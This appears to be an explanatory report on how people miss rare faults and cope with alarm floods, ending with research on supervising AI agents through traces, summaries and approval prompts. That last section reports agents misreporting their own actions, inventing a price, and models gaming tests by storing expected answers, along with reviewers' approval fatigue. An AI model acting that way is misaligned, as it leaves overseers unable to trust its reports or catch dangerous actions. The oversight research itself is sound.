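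Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a different explanation, based on 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. Mind wandering can look like a stricter criterion, because someone who isn't looking reports no faults and raises no false alarms. But it should also lower measured sensitivity. If the supervisor with a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion ignored half the records, they would report 42% of the faults and 8% of the normal records, lowering their measured d′ to 1.2. Caruso and colleagues found no such drop on average, so mind wandering is unlikely to be the main cause in most experiments.

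### Radiologists and rare cancers

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that their results applied to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while their participants spent less than three seconds on each search. They cited a 2003 study by David Gur and colleagues, which found that prevalence had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, reply that Gur's team measured overall accuracy, which can stay the same when the criterion changes. A later analysis of the same data found a change in the radiologists' confidence ratings.

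Evans and colleagues then inserted 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal clinical work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists had agreed to take part but did not recognize these cases, which raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, so half of the cases they saw there had cancer.

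The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but that difference could be due to chance.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than prevalence. Radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on them. They found more cancers there, even though this knowledge might be expected to make them less careful. The published rates also give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so a stricter criterion in the clinic may not account for the whole gap. These estimates are rough because there were only 50 cases of each kind.

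People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target if it rarely appears. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may simply have been harder to see. Still, a supervisor who regularly catches common faults may miss an unfamiliar one.

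### Threat image projection

Real bombs are so rare that most airport screeners never see one at work. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of bombs, guns and knives into X-ray images of passengers' bags. It typically adds a fictional threat to between 1% and 4% of bags, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the inserted picture; otherwise, staff search the bag. The aim is to show screeners threats more often, give them feedback and measure how many threats they find.

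The evidence for using fictional threats is strongest when they are used to measure how well screeners detect threats. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more fictional threats also did better in the covert tests. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower share than they found of the fictional threats.

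Some of the fictional threats that software inserts into X-ray images of baggage are too easy to spot. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 of these images. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an unnatural angle to the things around it, which made it easier to spot. Removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The choice of bag made a bigger difference, because the software often puts threats into nearly empty trays. Without the simplest images, the detection rate was about ten percentage points lower.

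It is much less clear that the projections keep detection of real threats high. Buser and colleagues did not compare the screeners with others who worked without projections. Screeners found a growing share of the fictional threats over the four years, but they may have learned to recognize the pictures. Threats also remained rare, since the airport added them to only 2.9% of bags. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people who couldn't correct themselves missed almost a fifth of the targets even when targets appeared in 10% of searches.

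Laboratory work gives some support for interrupting a search with short bursts of frequent targets and feedback. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only the bursts improved detection of rare targets. They also increased false alarms, as would happen if searchers became more willing to report a target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

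Projecting fictional threats can also create a new way to miss a real one. If every threat a screener has found was fictional, they may relax when the system reports that the latest one was not, and assume that the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues recommend frequent covert tests partly for this reason.

### From images to logs

Few experiments have directly tested people reading logs, so most conclusions about log reading are extrapolations. The vigilance decline probably applies best to watching records live. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that signals in vigilance experiments disappear quickly, while a medical image stays until the expert moves on. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline over a watch if the signals remain visible. A stored log also stays available, so its reader can take a break without missing anything.

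The rarity of faults is harder to avoid, because few of the alarms a supervisor reviews may be real even after a detector has filtered the records. In Axelsson's example, only 20 of the officer's 1,020 daily alarms, or 2%, were real. An officer who missed 30% of the real alarms, as people did in the experiments, would dismiss six a day. The officer might still catch every intrusion, since each intrusion produced ten alarms, but a fault that raises only one alarm would be missed if that alarm were dismissed.

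Reading a log also differs from looking for a gun. Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, quotes the engineer Jens Rasmussen, who contrasts laboratory tasks, which have a clear target and fixed instructions, with industrial work, where operators have to infer their detailed goals. Laboratory trials are also usually independent, while events in a real system are closely connected. An experienced supervisor can use those connections and may look for other odd records after finding one. But a fault that nobody has described in advance is harder to recognize than a gun. If d′ is 1 instead of 2 and one record in 100 is faulty, the criterion that minimizes mistakes rises to 5.1, and a supervisor using it would report almost nothing.

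Targets are also far rarer in unfiltered logs than in the searches researchers have tested. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues pooled had targets in 2% to 5% of images, but only 2 in 100,000 of Axelsson's records came from intrusions. At three seconds per record, a participant would need about 42 hours to see one target. Evans and colleagues got around a similar problem by adding test cases to real work for nine months, and a company could do the same by planting faults in its own logs.

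## Alarms and alarm floods

Supervisors rely on alarms, so what they notice depends largely on what an alarm's designer decided in advance. The designer chose what to measure, how far the measurement could move from normal before the alarm went off, and how urgent the signal would look or sound.

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) lists the alarm settings chosen for heart monitors in five intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital. With the manufacturer's settings, a three-second pause in the heartbeat produced only a silent text message. The hospital changed this to two beeps and lowered the upper limit for heart rate from 150 beats a minute to 130. For short runs of one kind of abnormal heartbeat, it replaced continual beeping with a single beep.

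*Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, says that every alarm should be relevant to the operator, have a defined response, and give the operator enough time to carry out that response before the situation gets worse. By this standard, designers who can't name a response to an event should log it without raising an alarm, but many raise one anyway. *Alarm management practical guide* (2021), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), notes that plants have many more alarms than they used to and often use them for routine notifications. An extra alarm once needed its own lamp and wiring, but in software it costs almost nothing.

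### How one fault sets off many alarms

When a database slows down, every program that depends on it slows down too. Suppose 40 programs use the database and each has three alarms, for slow responses, failed requests and a growing queue. A single fault can then set off 120 correct alarms, 119 of which add little to the first.

The number of alarms also tends to grow faster as the fault spreads. Imagine a plant where each disturbed part sets off one alarm and disturbs two more parts a minute later:

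| Minute | New alarms | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 15 |
| 5 | 16 | 31 |
| 6 | 32 | 63 |

An operator who needs ten seconds to read an alarm can read six a minute, and so falls behind in the fourth minute. By then the disturbance has reached 15 parts, and there is less time to stop it. The operator's attempts to contain the fault can trigger more alarms. For example, shutting down a pump may set off alarms for low flow and low pressure.

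Reading the oldest alarm first helps, but it doesn't always reveal the cause. Designers give alarms different limits and delays, so a sensitive alarm on a side effect can go off before a slower one on the part that failed.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as designed to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, but then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the operators had relied on a light that showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators thought the system was too full and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor's core was uncovered for long periods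 and severely damaged. According to the Commission, the core would have survived the stuck valve if the operators had left the pumps alone.

More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages of the Three Mile Island accident, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* recounts that Craig Faust, one of the operators, later said he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel because it wasn't giving them any useful information. A shift supervisor testified that even before the accident, there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room.

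A printer listed the alarms for the operators, but it ran more than an hour and a half behind events and jammed at one point, losing some of the information. A printer doesn't have to be especially slow to fall that far behind. If alarms arrive at 40 a minute for an hour and the printer handles 15 a minute, 1,500 alarms are waiting at the end of the hour, and a new one will take 100 minutes to appear.

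Burns and Roe, the engineering firm that designed the plant, had recognized during the design stage that too many alarms would be dangerous, but never resolved the problem. Besides the alarm flood, the Commission blamed poor training, inadequate procedures and the misleading light. Operators who were sure the valve had closed might have misread even a much shorter list of alarms, but the flood made it harder for them to find the evidence that they were wrong.

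### Milford Haven, 1994

On July 24, 1994, an explosion struck the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. According to HSE, staff faced a barrage of alarms in the five hours before the explosion. A lightning storm had disturbed the refinery that morning. Liquid then kept flowing into a vessel but could not leave it, because an outlet valve was shut while the control system showed it as open.

According to HSE's investigation report, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. If they had shared the alarms equally, each would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, acknowledge it and decide what to do.

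Acknowledging alarms at that speed leaves no time to work out what is happening. An operator could have found the problem by comparing the flow of liquid into the vessel with the flow out, but none of the 275 alarms made that comparison.

### What counts as a manageable rate

Industry guidelines set limits on how many alarms an operator should get. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), which draws on the main engineering standards, gives these benchmarks for large plants with a central control room:

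- In normal operation, there should be about one alarm every ten minutes at each operator's console. More than two is poor.
- A flood starts when there are more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes.
- The system should be in a flood less than 1% of the time.
- About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.
- Fewer than five alarms should have been active for as long as a day or so (one of the standards allows up to ten).

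The first benchmark assumes that an operator takes ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond. This figure is a rule of thumb, and the guidance cites no experiment showing that performance drops suddenly at a particular alarm rate.

An explosion at an Australian gas plant in September 1998 killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, reports that the plant's operators routinely ignored alarms. They got 300 to 400 a day, and 8,500 during one incident.

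| Situation | Alarms per ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Benchmark for normal operation | 1 |
| Australian gas plant, ordinary day | 2 to 3 |
| Start of a flood | More than 10 |
| Australian gas plant, during one incident | About 120 |
| Milford Haven, last 11 minutes | 250 |

The table makes the plants look somewhat worse than they were, because the accident figures cover a whole plant or a pair of operators while the benchmarks are for one console. Even so, the operators in Australia had learned to ignore alarms on days when the rate was only two or three times the benchmark. They probably did so as much because few of the alarms mattered as because there were so many.

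### Alarm fatigue in intensive care

Hospitals have the best counts of alarms in everyday work. Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the patient monitors on 77 intensive care beds in March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, a rate the researchers put at 187 per bed per day. At that rate, a nurse looking after two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

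Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six dangerous heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. They did not check the other alarms, so this figure doesn't apply to the whole 2.5 million. Many true alarms were no more useful than the false ones. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, all but about 12 (93%) were for episodes too short to need treatment.

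Staff who work with so many alarms become desensitized and respond late or stop responding, a problem usually called alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died at a prestigious hospital after the monitor had given several alarms for a low heart rate. None of the staff working that day remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

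Researchers use the term "alarm fatigue" loosely. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a 2025 review, found no universally accepted definition. The term covers nurses who no longer notice an alarm as well as those who hear it and decide it is probably false. A more noticeable sound might help the first group but would only annoy the second.

*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviewed nine studies of hospitals' attempts to reduce the alarm burden, most of them from the United States. Studies of programmes that combined several measures, such as adjusting the limits to each patient, training nurses and improving the sensors, tended to report fewer alarms that required no action. In one study, adjusting the limits for heart rate and breathing by about 15% removed up to 43% of these alarms. In another, the total number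 of alarms rose after staff adjusted the limits. The review also cites a meta-analysis that found only a small overall effect on the number of alarms.

In *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical about combined programmes. They found no good evidence that these work better than single measures, or that the improvements last. Both reviews found little direct evidence on whether patients were safer. So a hospital can probably cut its alarms, but it can't assume that nurses will then catch more emergencies.

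### When ignoring an alarm is reasonable

Since most alarms can be false when faults are rare, checking them all may not be worth the time. A supervisor who wants to avoid wasted effort should check an alarm if:

- precision × cost of missing a real fault > cost of checking one alarm

If one alarm in 100 is real and each check takes five minutes, finding a real fault takes an average of 500 minutes. Ignoring the alarms saves time if a missed fault means an hour of repairs, but someone should check all 100 if it means a patient's death.

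Sometimes an operator doesn't have time to check every alarm, even though every check would be worthwhile. If 30 alarms arrive each hour and each takes five minutes to check, an hour's alarms take two and a half hours. The operator has to ignore more than half of them and can only try to choose well which ones to check. The same limit applies to anyone who approves an AI agent's requests all day.

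An operator who has stopped checking an alarm doesn't find out whether it was real. If an engineer repairs a faulty sensor and the alarm becomes right half the time, the operator has no reason to start checking it again unless somebody tells them about the improvement.

Experiments confirm that people respond less often to less reliable alarms. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had students work on a demanding task while alarms interrupted them. The alarms were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the percentage of alarms that were real, and the rest responded to nearly all of them or hardly any.

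Answering alarms only as often as they prove real is understandable but rarely the best policy. If 25 of 100 alarms are real and all look alike, someone who answers 25 at random will catch about six real ones and miss 19. Unless time is short, it is better to answer all of them or none, depending on how serious a miss would be.

False alarms don't always make people miss real ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, analysed 495 warnings that two aircraft might come too close, about 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored real ones or reacted more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the warning came. They could see the aircraft on their screens and judge the danger for themselves, which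 someone who has only the alarm cannot do.

### Correct decisions with wrong explanations

If people have to dismiss most alarms, their employer needs to know whether they dismiss the right ones. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested this at a working security centre in a German-speaking country. Twelve analysts had 30 minutes to judge six cases, taken from alarms the centre had handled some weeks earlier. Using their normal tools, they decided whether each case was a true or a false alarm and wrote down why.

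| What had caused the alarm | True or false alarm | Correct decisions, out of 12 | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own scheduled security scan | False | 12 | 8 |
| Software developers' permitted connections | False | 11 | 1 |
| A computer contacting an attacker's server | True | 9 | 5 |
| Windows checking its internet connection | False | 9 | 2 |
| An unstable Wi-Fi connection | False | 9 | 3 |
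| A malicious script | True | 10 | 4 |

The analysts got 60 of the 72 decisions right, or 83%. Moosmann and colleagues counted 22 correct explanations, although the figures for the six cases add up to 23. By their count, about 37% of the correct decisions came with a correct reason. Some analysts just repeated the alarm's name. One wrote that the system had prevented the action, so everything was fine.

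The gap is clearest in the developers' connections, where eleven analysts recognized a false alarm but only one explained that a special firewall rule allowed the traffic. Some said that it looked normal. That was enough to reach the right answer here, but an intruder's traffic from a developer's computer might look just as normal. An analyst who knows about the rule can at least check which computers and connections it is meant to cover.

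The 83% figure is also less impressive than it seems, because four of the six cases were false alarms and an analyst who called every case false would have scored 67%. In the 24 decisions about real threats, analysts wrongly dismissed the threat four times and left one answer blank.

Moosmann and colleagues scored the Windows connection check as a false alarm, but according to a footnote it was a true one, because that machine should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, the three analysts marked wrong on this case were correct, the other nine were not, and the overall score falls to 75%.

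Analysts who explained a decision poorly weren't necessarily guessing. They had about five minutes per case, and Moosmann and colleagues concede that some may have known the reason but expressed it badly. The study also covers only one centre and a handful of cases, so its percentages may not hold elsewhere.

Counting correct decisions seems to be a bad way to evaluate the people who check alarms. At the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, for example, an analyst who dismissed every alarm without looking would almost always be right. A useful test has to include enough real or planted threats and count missed threats separately from false alarms. Analysts should also have to name the record that settled the matter, so that a colleague can look it up. Writing this down for every alarm would take too long. At two minutes each, 100 alarms a day would take more than three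 hours, while asking about five picked at random would take ten minutes.

### What alarm-reduction methods can hide

Every method that removes alarms can also remove one that matters. How serious this is depends on the method and on what operators would otherwise have done with the alarms.

Grouping combines alarms that seem to have the same cause. In the database example, the operator would get one message listing 40 slow programs instead of 120 separate alarms. But if a second, unrelated fault starts during the first, its alarms can be hidden in the group. At Three Mile Island, the turbine shut down first, and the relief valve stuck open shortly afterwards. A program that attributed every later alarm to the shutdown would have hidden the signs of the open valve. A safer program would group only the alarms that normally follow a shutdown and show any others separately.

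Suppression by operating state silences alarms that are irrelevant in the current situation, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that is switched off. It works only if the software has the correct state. At both Three Mile Island and Milford Haven, the control room display showed the wrong position for a crucial valve, and software relying on the same signal could have silenced the alarms that contradicted it. The software should therefore take the state from a separate measurement where possible, such as the flow through the pipe.

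Operators can also silence a nuisance alarm themselves, which the IChemE Safety Centre calls shelving. The Centre describes controls such as a time limit, after which the alarm comes back. A time limit prevents the build-up of old exceptions that Dhananjeyan and U found in security rules.

Some software companies sound alarms only when users suffer, for example when customers' requests fail, and not when a processor runs hot or a disk fills up. This removes most of the duplicates in a flood, and the remaining alarms are usually worth someone's time. But these alarms come only after users are affected, and they miss any harm that users don't notice. Equifax's website worked normally while attackers copied the company's data. Knight Capital completed its customers' orders, and the extra trades hurt only the firm. Internal measurements also reveal faults while the system is still compensating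 for them, like the leak that a controller hides by opening a valve. A team can put these measurements in a daily report so that they don't interrupt anyone, if nothing in the report can become an emergency within a day.

Silent messages can matter too. On the monitors that Drew and colleagues studied, a noisy heart signal first triggers a silent text message, "Artifact". If the noise continues, the monitor sounds an alarm and stops checking for dangerous rhythms. A hospital that had hidden the text as a mere technical detail would have lost the chance to fix the sensor before this happened.

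These objections are weaker than they look because they assume the operator would otherwise read every alarm, which nobody can do during a flood. The two operators at Milford Haven missed most of the 275 alarms, and nobody had chosen which ones. A designer who suppresses alarms deliberately can at least keep the most important ones in view and the rest in the log. The objections carry more weight for a quiet system with a few alarms a day, since the operator could have read them all.

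Some improvements avoid the trade-off because they add evidence instead of removing alarms. Drew and colleagues found that monitors raised false alarms when the heart signal was weak in some of the seven available views but clear in others, and recommended using all seven. At the security centre, analysts often complained of missing information that was already in the logs or in a database of the company's computers. Moosmann and colleagues suggest attaching such details to the alarm automatically, so that an analyst would see at once that a suspicious scan came from the company's own scanner.

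Before a team changes its alarms, it can run the new settings on the past month's or year's records, as the IChemE Safety Centre suggests, and see which alarms would have disappeared. If no serious faults occurred in that period, almost any reduction in alarms will look safe, so the test should also include records from past accidents or simulated faults.

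## Reading the record of an AI agent's work

Someone who checks an alarm still has to read the record of the case. If an AI agent did the work, that record is called a trace, and the agent wrote much of it. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code.

### What a trace contains

If someone asks an agent to order a pizza, the trace will typically include these parts:

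| Part of the trace | Where it comes from | How it can mislead a reader |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The user | It leaves out wishes that the user didn't think to mention |
| The plan | The model | The agent may not follow it |
| The reasons for each step | The model | They may not be what led to the step |
| Tool calls, such as clicks and commands | The software that runs the agent | They show what the agent tried, not whether it worked |
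| Results and screenshots | Websites and other programs | They may be incomplete, for example if a page had not finished loading |
| Summaries and the final answer | The model | They may leave out or misreport what happened |

A programmer writes an ordinary log message once, and the program prints it whenever it reaches that line. An AI agent writes new sentences for every task, and it can report that it added an item to a shopping cart even if it didn't. It also gives reasons for its actions, which ordinary logs rarely do, and a supervisor can easily accept a wrong action when the reason given for it is sensible.

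The tool calls are better evidence than the descriptions the model writes afterwards. But a recorded click on "Add to cart" shows only that the agent sent a command, not that the item was added, just as the valve light at Three Mile Island showed only that the valve had been signaled to close, not that it had closed.

Traces are also long. A coding agent's trace includes the code it wrote, and the reader has to work out what that code will do when it runs.

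### Reading the full trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find an agent's mistakes. The team, mostly from Microsoft Research, ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

In the first study, people worked with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a browser, runs code and lists its steps next to screenshots. They ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, the results were:

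| Task | Wrong results | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 | An extra item was missing from the cart |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent never scrolled down to the appetizer recipes |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent made up the youth price |

The one failure with the pizza came from a participant who had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two.

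In the aquarium task, the agent estimated the youth price in six attempts because it couldn't find the real one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had also assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, said that this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway.

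These failure rates measure how well people and the agent did together, not how often people missed errors. Some participants saw a mistake but could not fix it, and others saw one but didn't mind. One participant got five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was probably good enough. A newer agent would also make fewer mistakes.

### Reading a summary

Participants complained that the traces were long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter displays. In the second study, 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first, judged whether the answers to finished tasks were correct. They always had access to the full trace as well.

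The flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. The citation display gave a written answer in which people could click on phrases to see the supporting screenshots. The specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum member would bring no guests. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
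|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with its own tasks, so some of the difference may be due to easier or harder questions. People's written explanations of their decisions are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show a sensible process, such as opening the right page and then doing a calculation, without showing that the agent misread a number on the page.

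Some participants found the specification confusing because it separated the facts from the order in which the agent had found them, and they went back to the full trace more often than with the other displays.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe this as a dilemma. A list of steps detailed enough to reveal a mistake is too long to read, but a summary can hide mistakes in how the agent carried out a step. The invented youth price might be one sentence in a long trace, and a summary such as "looked up the prices and compared the totals" would omit it. Whoever writes the summary has to know which details matter in order to keep that sentence. Woods and colleagues found this difficulty at the centre of data overload.

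Neither kind of display shows much about what the agent didn't do. Participants wanted to know which sources it had ignored and what it had looked for but not found. One said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

### A faster display and more confident mistakes

For the third study, the researchers combined the full trace with the specification. Each requirement had a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the reader to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per task.

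The study reports its results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that researchers can compare measures with different units. When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 271 seconds on average with the ordinary display and 230 with the new one. The calculation is:

- difference: 229.6 − 270.8 = −41.2 seconds
- pooled standard deviation of the times: about 61.7 seconds
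- −41.2 ÷ 61.7 ≈ −0.67
- multiplied by 0.97 to correct for the small sample: −0.65

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | Ordinary display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time for all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
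| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. For the time to reject a wrong answer, it runs from a very large improvement to a slight slowdown, so the new display may not have made people faster. Only the interval for how confident people were when they missed an error excludes zero, and it barely does. That interval is probably too narrow, because it appears to treat every judgment as independent although each participant made several.

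The accuracy result is less encouraging than it looks from the 0.18 figure. The percentages amount to 35 correct judgments out of 48 with the ordinary display and 37 with the new one. The other published averages imply that people identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new one did not help this group find more errors. The two extra correct judgments came from accepting right answers that people with the ordinary display had rejected.

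The display may have made participants more confident when they missed an error. The researchers filled in the requirements by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green check mark. They suspect that these marks contributed to the false confidence. Many participants also did the task themselves in the browser, which few people would do every day, and the researchers note that this may have hidden a difference between the displays.

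Participants missed 11 of 24 errors even though they knew it was a test and half of the answers were wrong. In ordinary work with a good agent, far fewer answers are wrong, so the prevalence effect would probably raise the share of errors that people miss.

### How developers supervise coding agents

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) report on interviews with 17 software developers who use agents at work, held in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers described four kinds of oversight:

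- Before a task, they limit what the agent can do, for example by listing files it must not delete.
- They draft a plan with the agent and split the work into small pieces.
- While the agent works, they watch its actions or reasoning and stop it if necessary.
- Afterwards, they review the result.

The developers talked most about reviewing results and rarely watched an agent at work. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this is partly because the developers gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly. The developers noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One had little trust in the agent's explanations of its own actions, estimating that they were wrong 10% of the time but always stated very confidently.

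Developers also struggled to review the agent's code because there was a lot of it and they found it harder to understand than their own. If they asked for a correction, they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed other parts. Most took shortcuts, but one developer still read and approved every line, since colleagues would rely on that person to know how the code worked.

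One shortcut was to treat the agent's plan as an account of what it had done. This saves a lot of reading, but the plan is written before the work, so it doesn't show whether the agent departed from it.

Another was to treat passed tests as proof that the code was correct. Tests are better evidence than a plan because they run the code, but they check only the cases somebody thought of. If three tests check the refunds for three orders, a program that stores those three answers will pass them all and fail on every other order. Some models have cheated in roughly this way. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people wrote or carefully reviewed tests that captured everything the product should do. That may be true, but people would then have to do the difficult reading in the tests instead, and several developers had the agent write those too.

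Developers also skimmed the agent's changes and explanations for anything odd, and they trusted the agent more in areas they didn't know. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding "they looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt safer if the answers agreed. This helps only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

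Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. They are sensible for a prototype that nobody will depend on. The interviews can't show how many faults developers missed by using them, because the researchers asked developers what they did but didn't inspect their work. The shortcuts become riskier as tasks get longer, because developers can miss more when they only glance at the work.

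### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people get so many of these requests that they stop paying close attention to them. The post reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%.

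If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading. To find out whether reviewers notice dangerous commands, someone has to plant some among the commands they review.

Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would refuse a clearly dangerous command that appeared in place of an ordinary request partway through each session. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

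The testers worked in a specially prepared environment, so they had less to lose than someone working on their own project. The fall from 17% to 5% may also have happened partly because the people who reached 50 requests tended to be those who click quickly. And Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most approval requests with its automated check. But the detection rate is so low that manual approval looks unreliable even allowing for these objections. If real users caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

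Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission requests entirely or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all requests switched off.

People are much more critical of plans and reject 39% of them. They may reject a plan just because they want the work done differently, so the figure doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous step. Still, users see plans less often and have opinions about what the plans cover. When the agent asks to run one command out of hundreds, users often have to work out what it is doing before they can judge the request.

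### Who authorized the action?

Approval fatigue also limits what a record can prove. A trace may show that a user approved a command when they only clicked a button out of habit.

Developers mostly keep traces for debugging, which means finding out why a program went wrong. Someone who wants to hold a person or company responsible has other questions. Suppose that a travel company's agent wrongly cancels a passenger's booking:

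| Question | What a debugging trace may show | What else the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The command to the booking system and the reply | Usually nothing |
| Who asked for it? | The instruction the agent received | Who gave it, and whether they had the right to |
| Which rule allowed it? | That the booking system accepted the command | The version of the company's policy in force at the time |
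| Did anyone approve it? | A click | What the person saw, and whether they clicked before the cancellation |
| How can the passenger object? | Nothing | A reference number for the action and someone who can reverse it |

The record of an agent's work may not show who authorized an action. If the agent uses a shared company account, a booking system will record that account and not the employee the agent was working for. When one agent passes work to another, Anthropic explains, the second receives the instruction where a user's message would normally be, so the task looks fully authorized even if no person asked for it.

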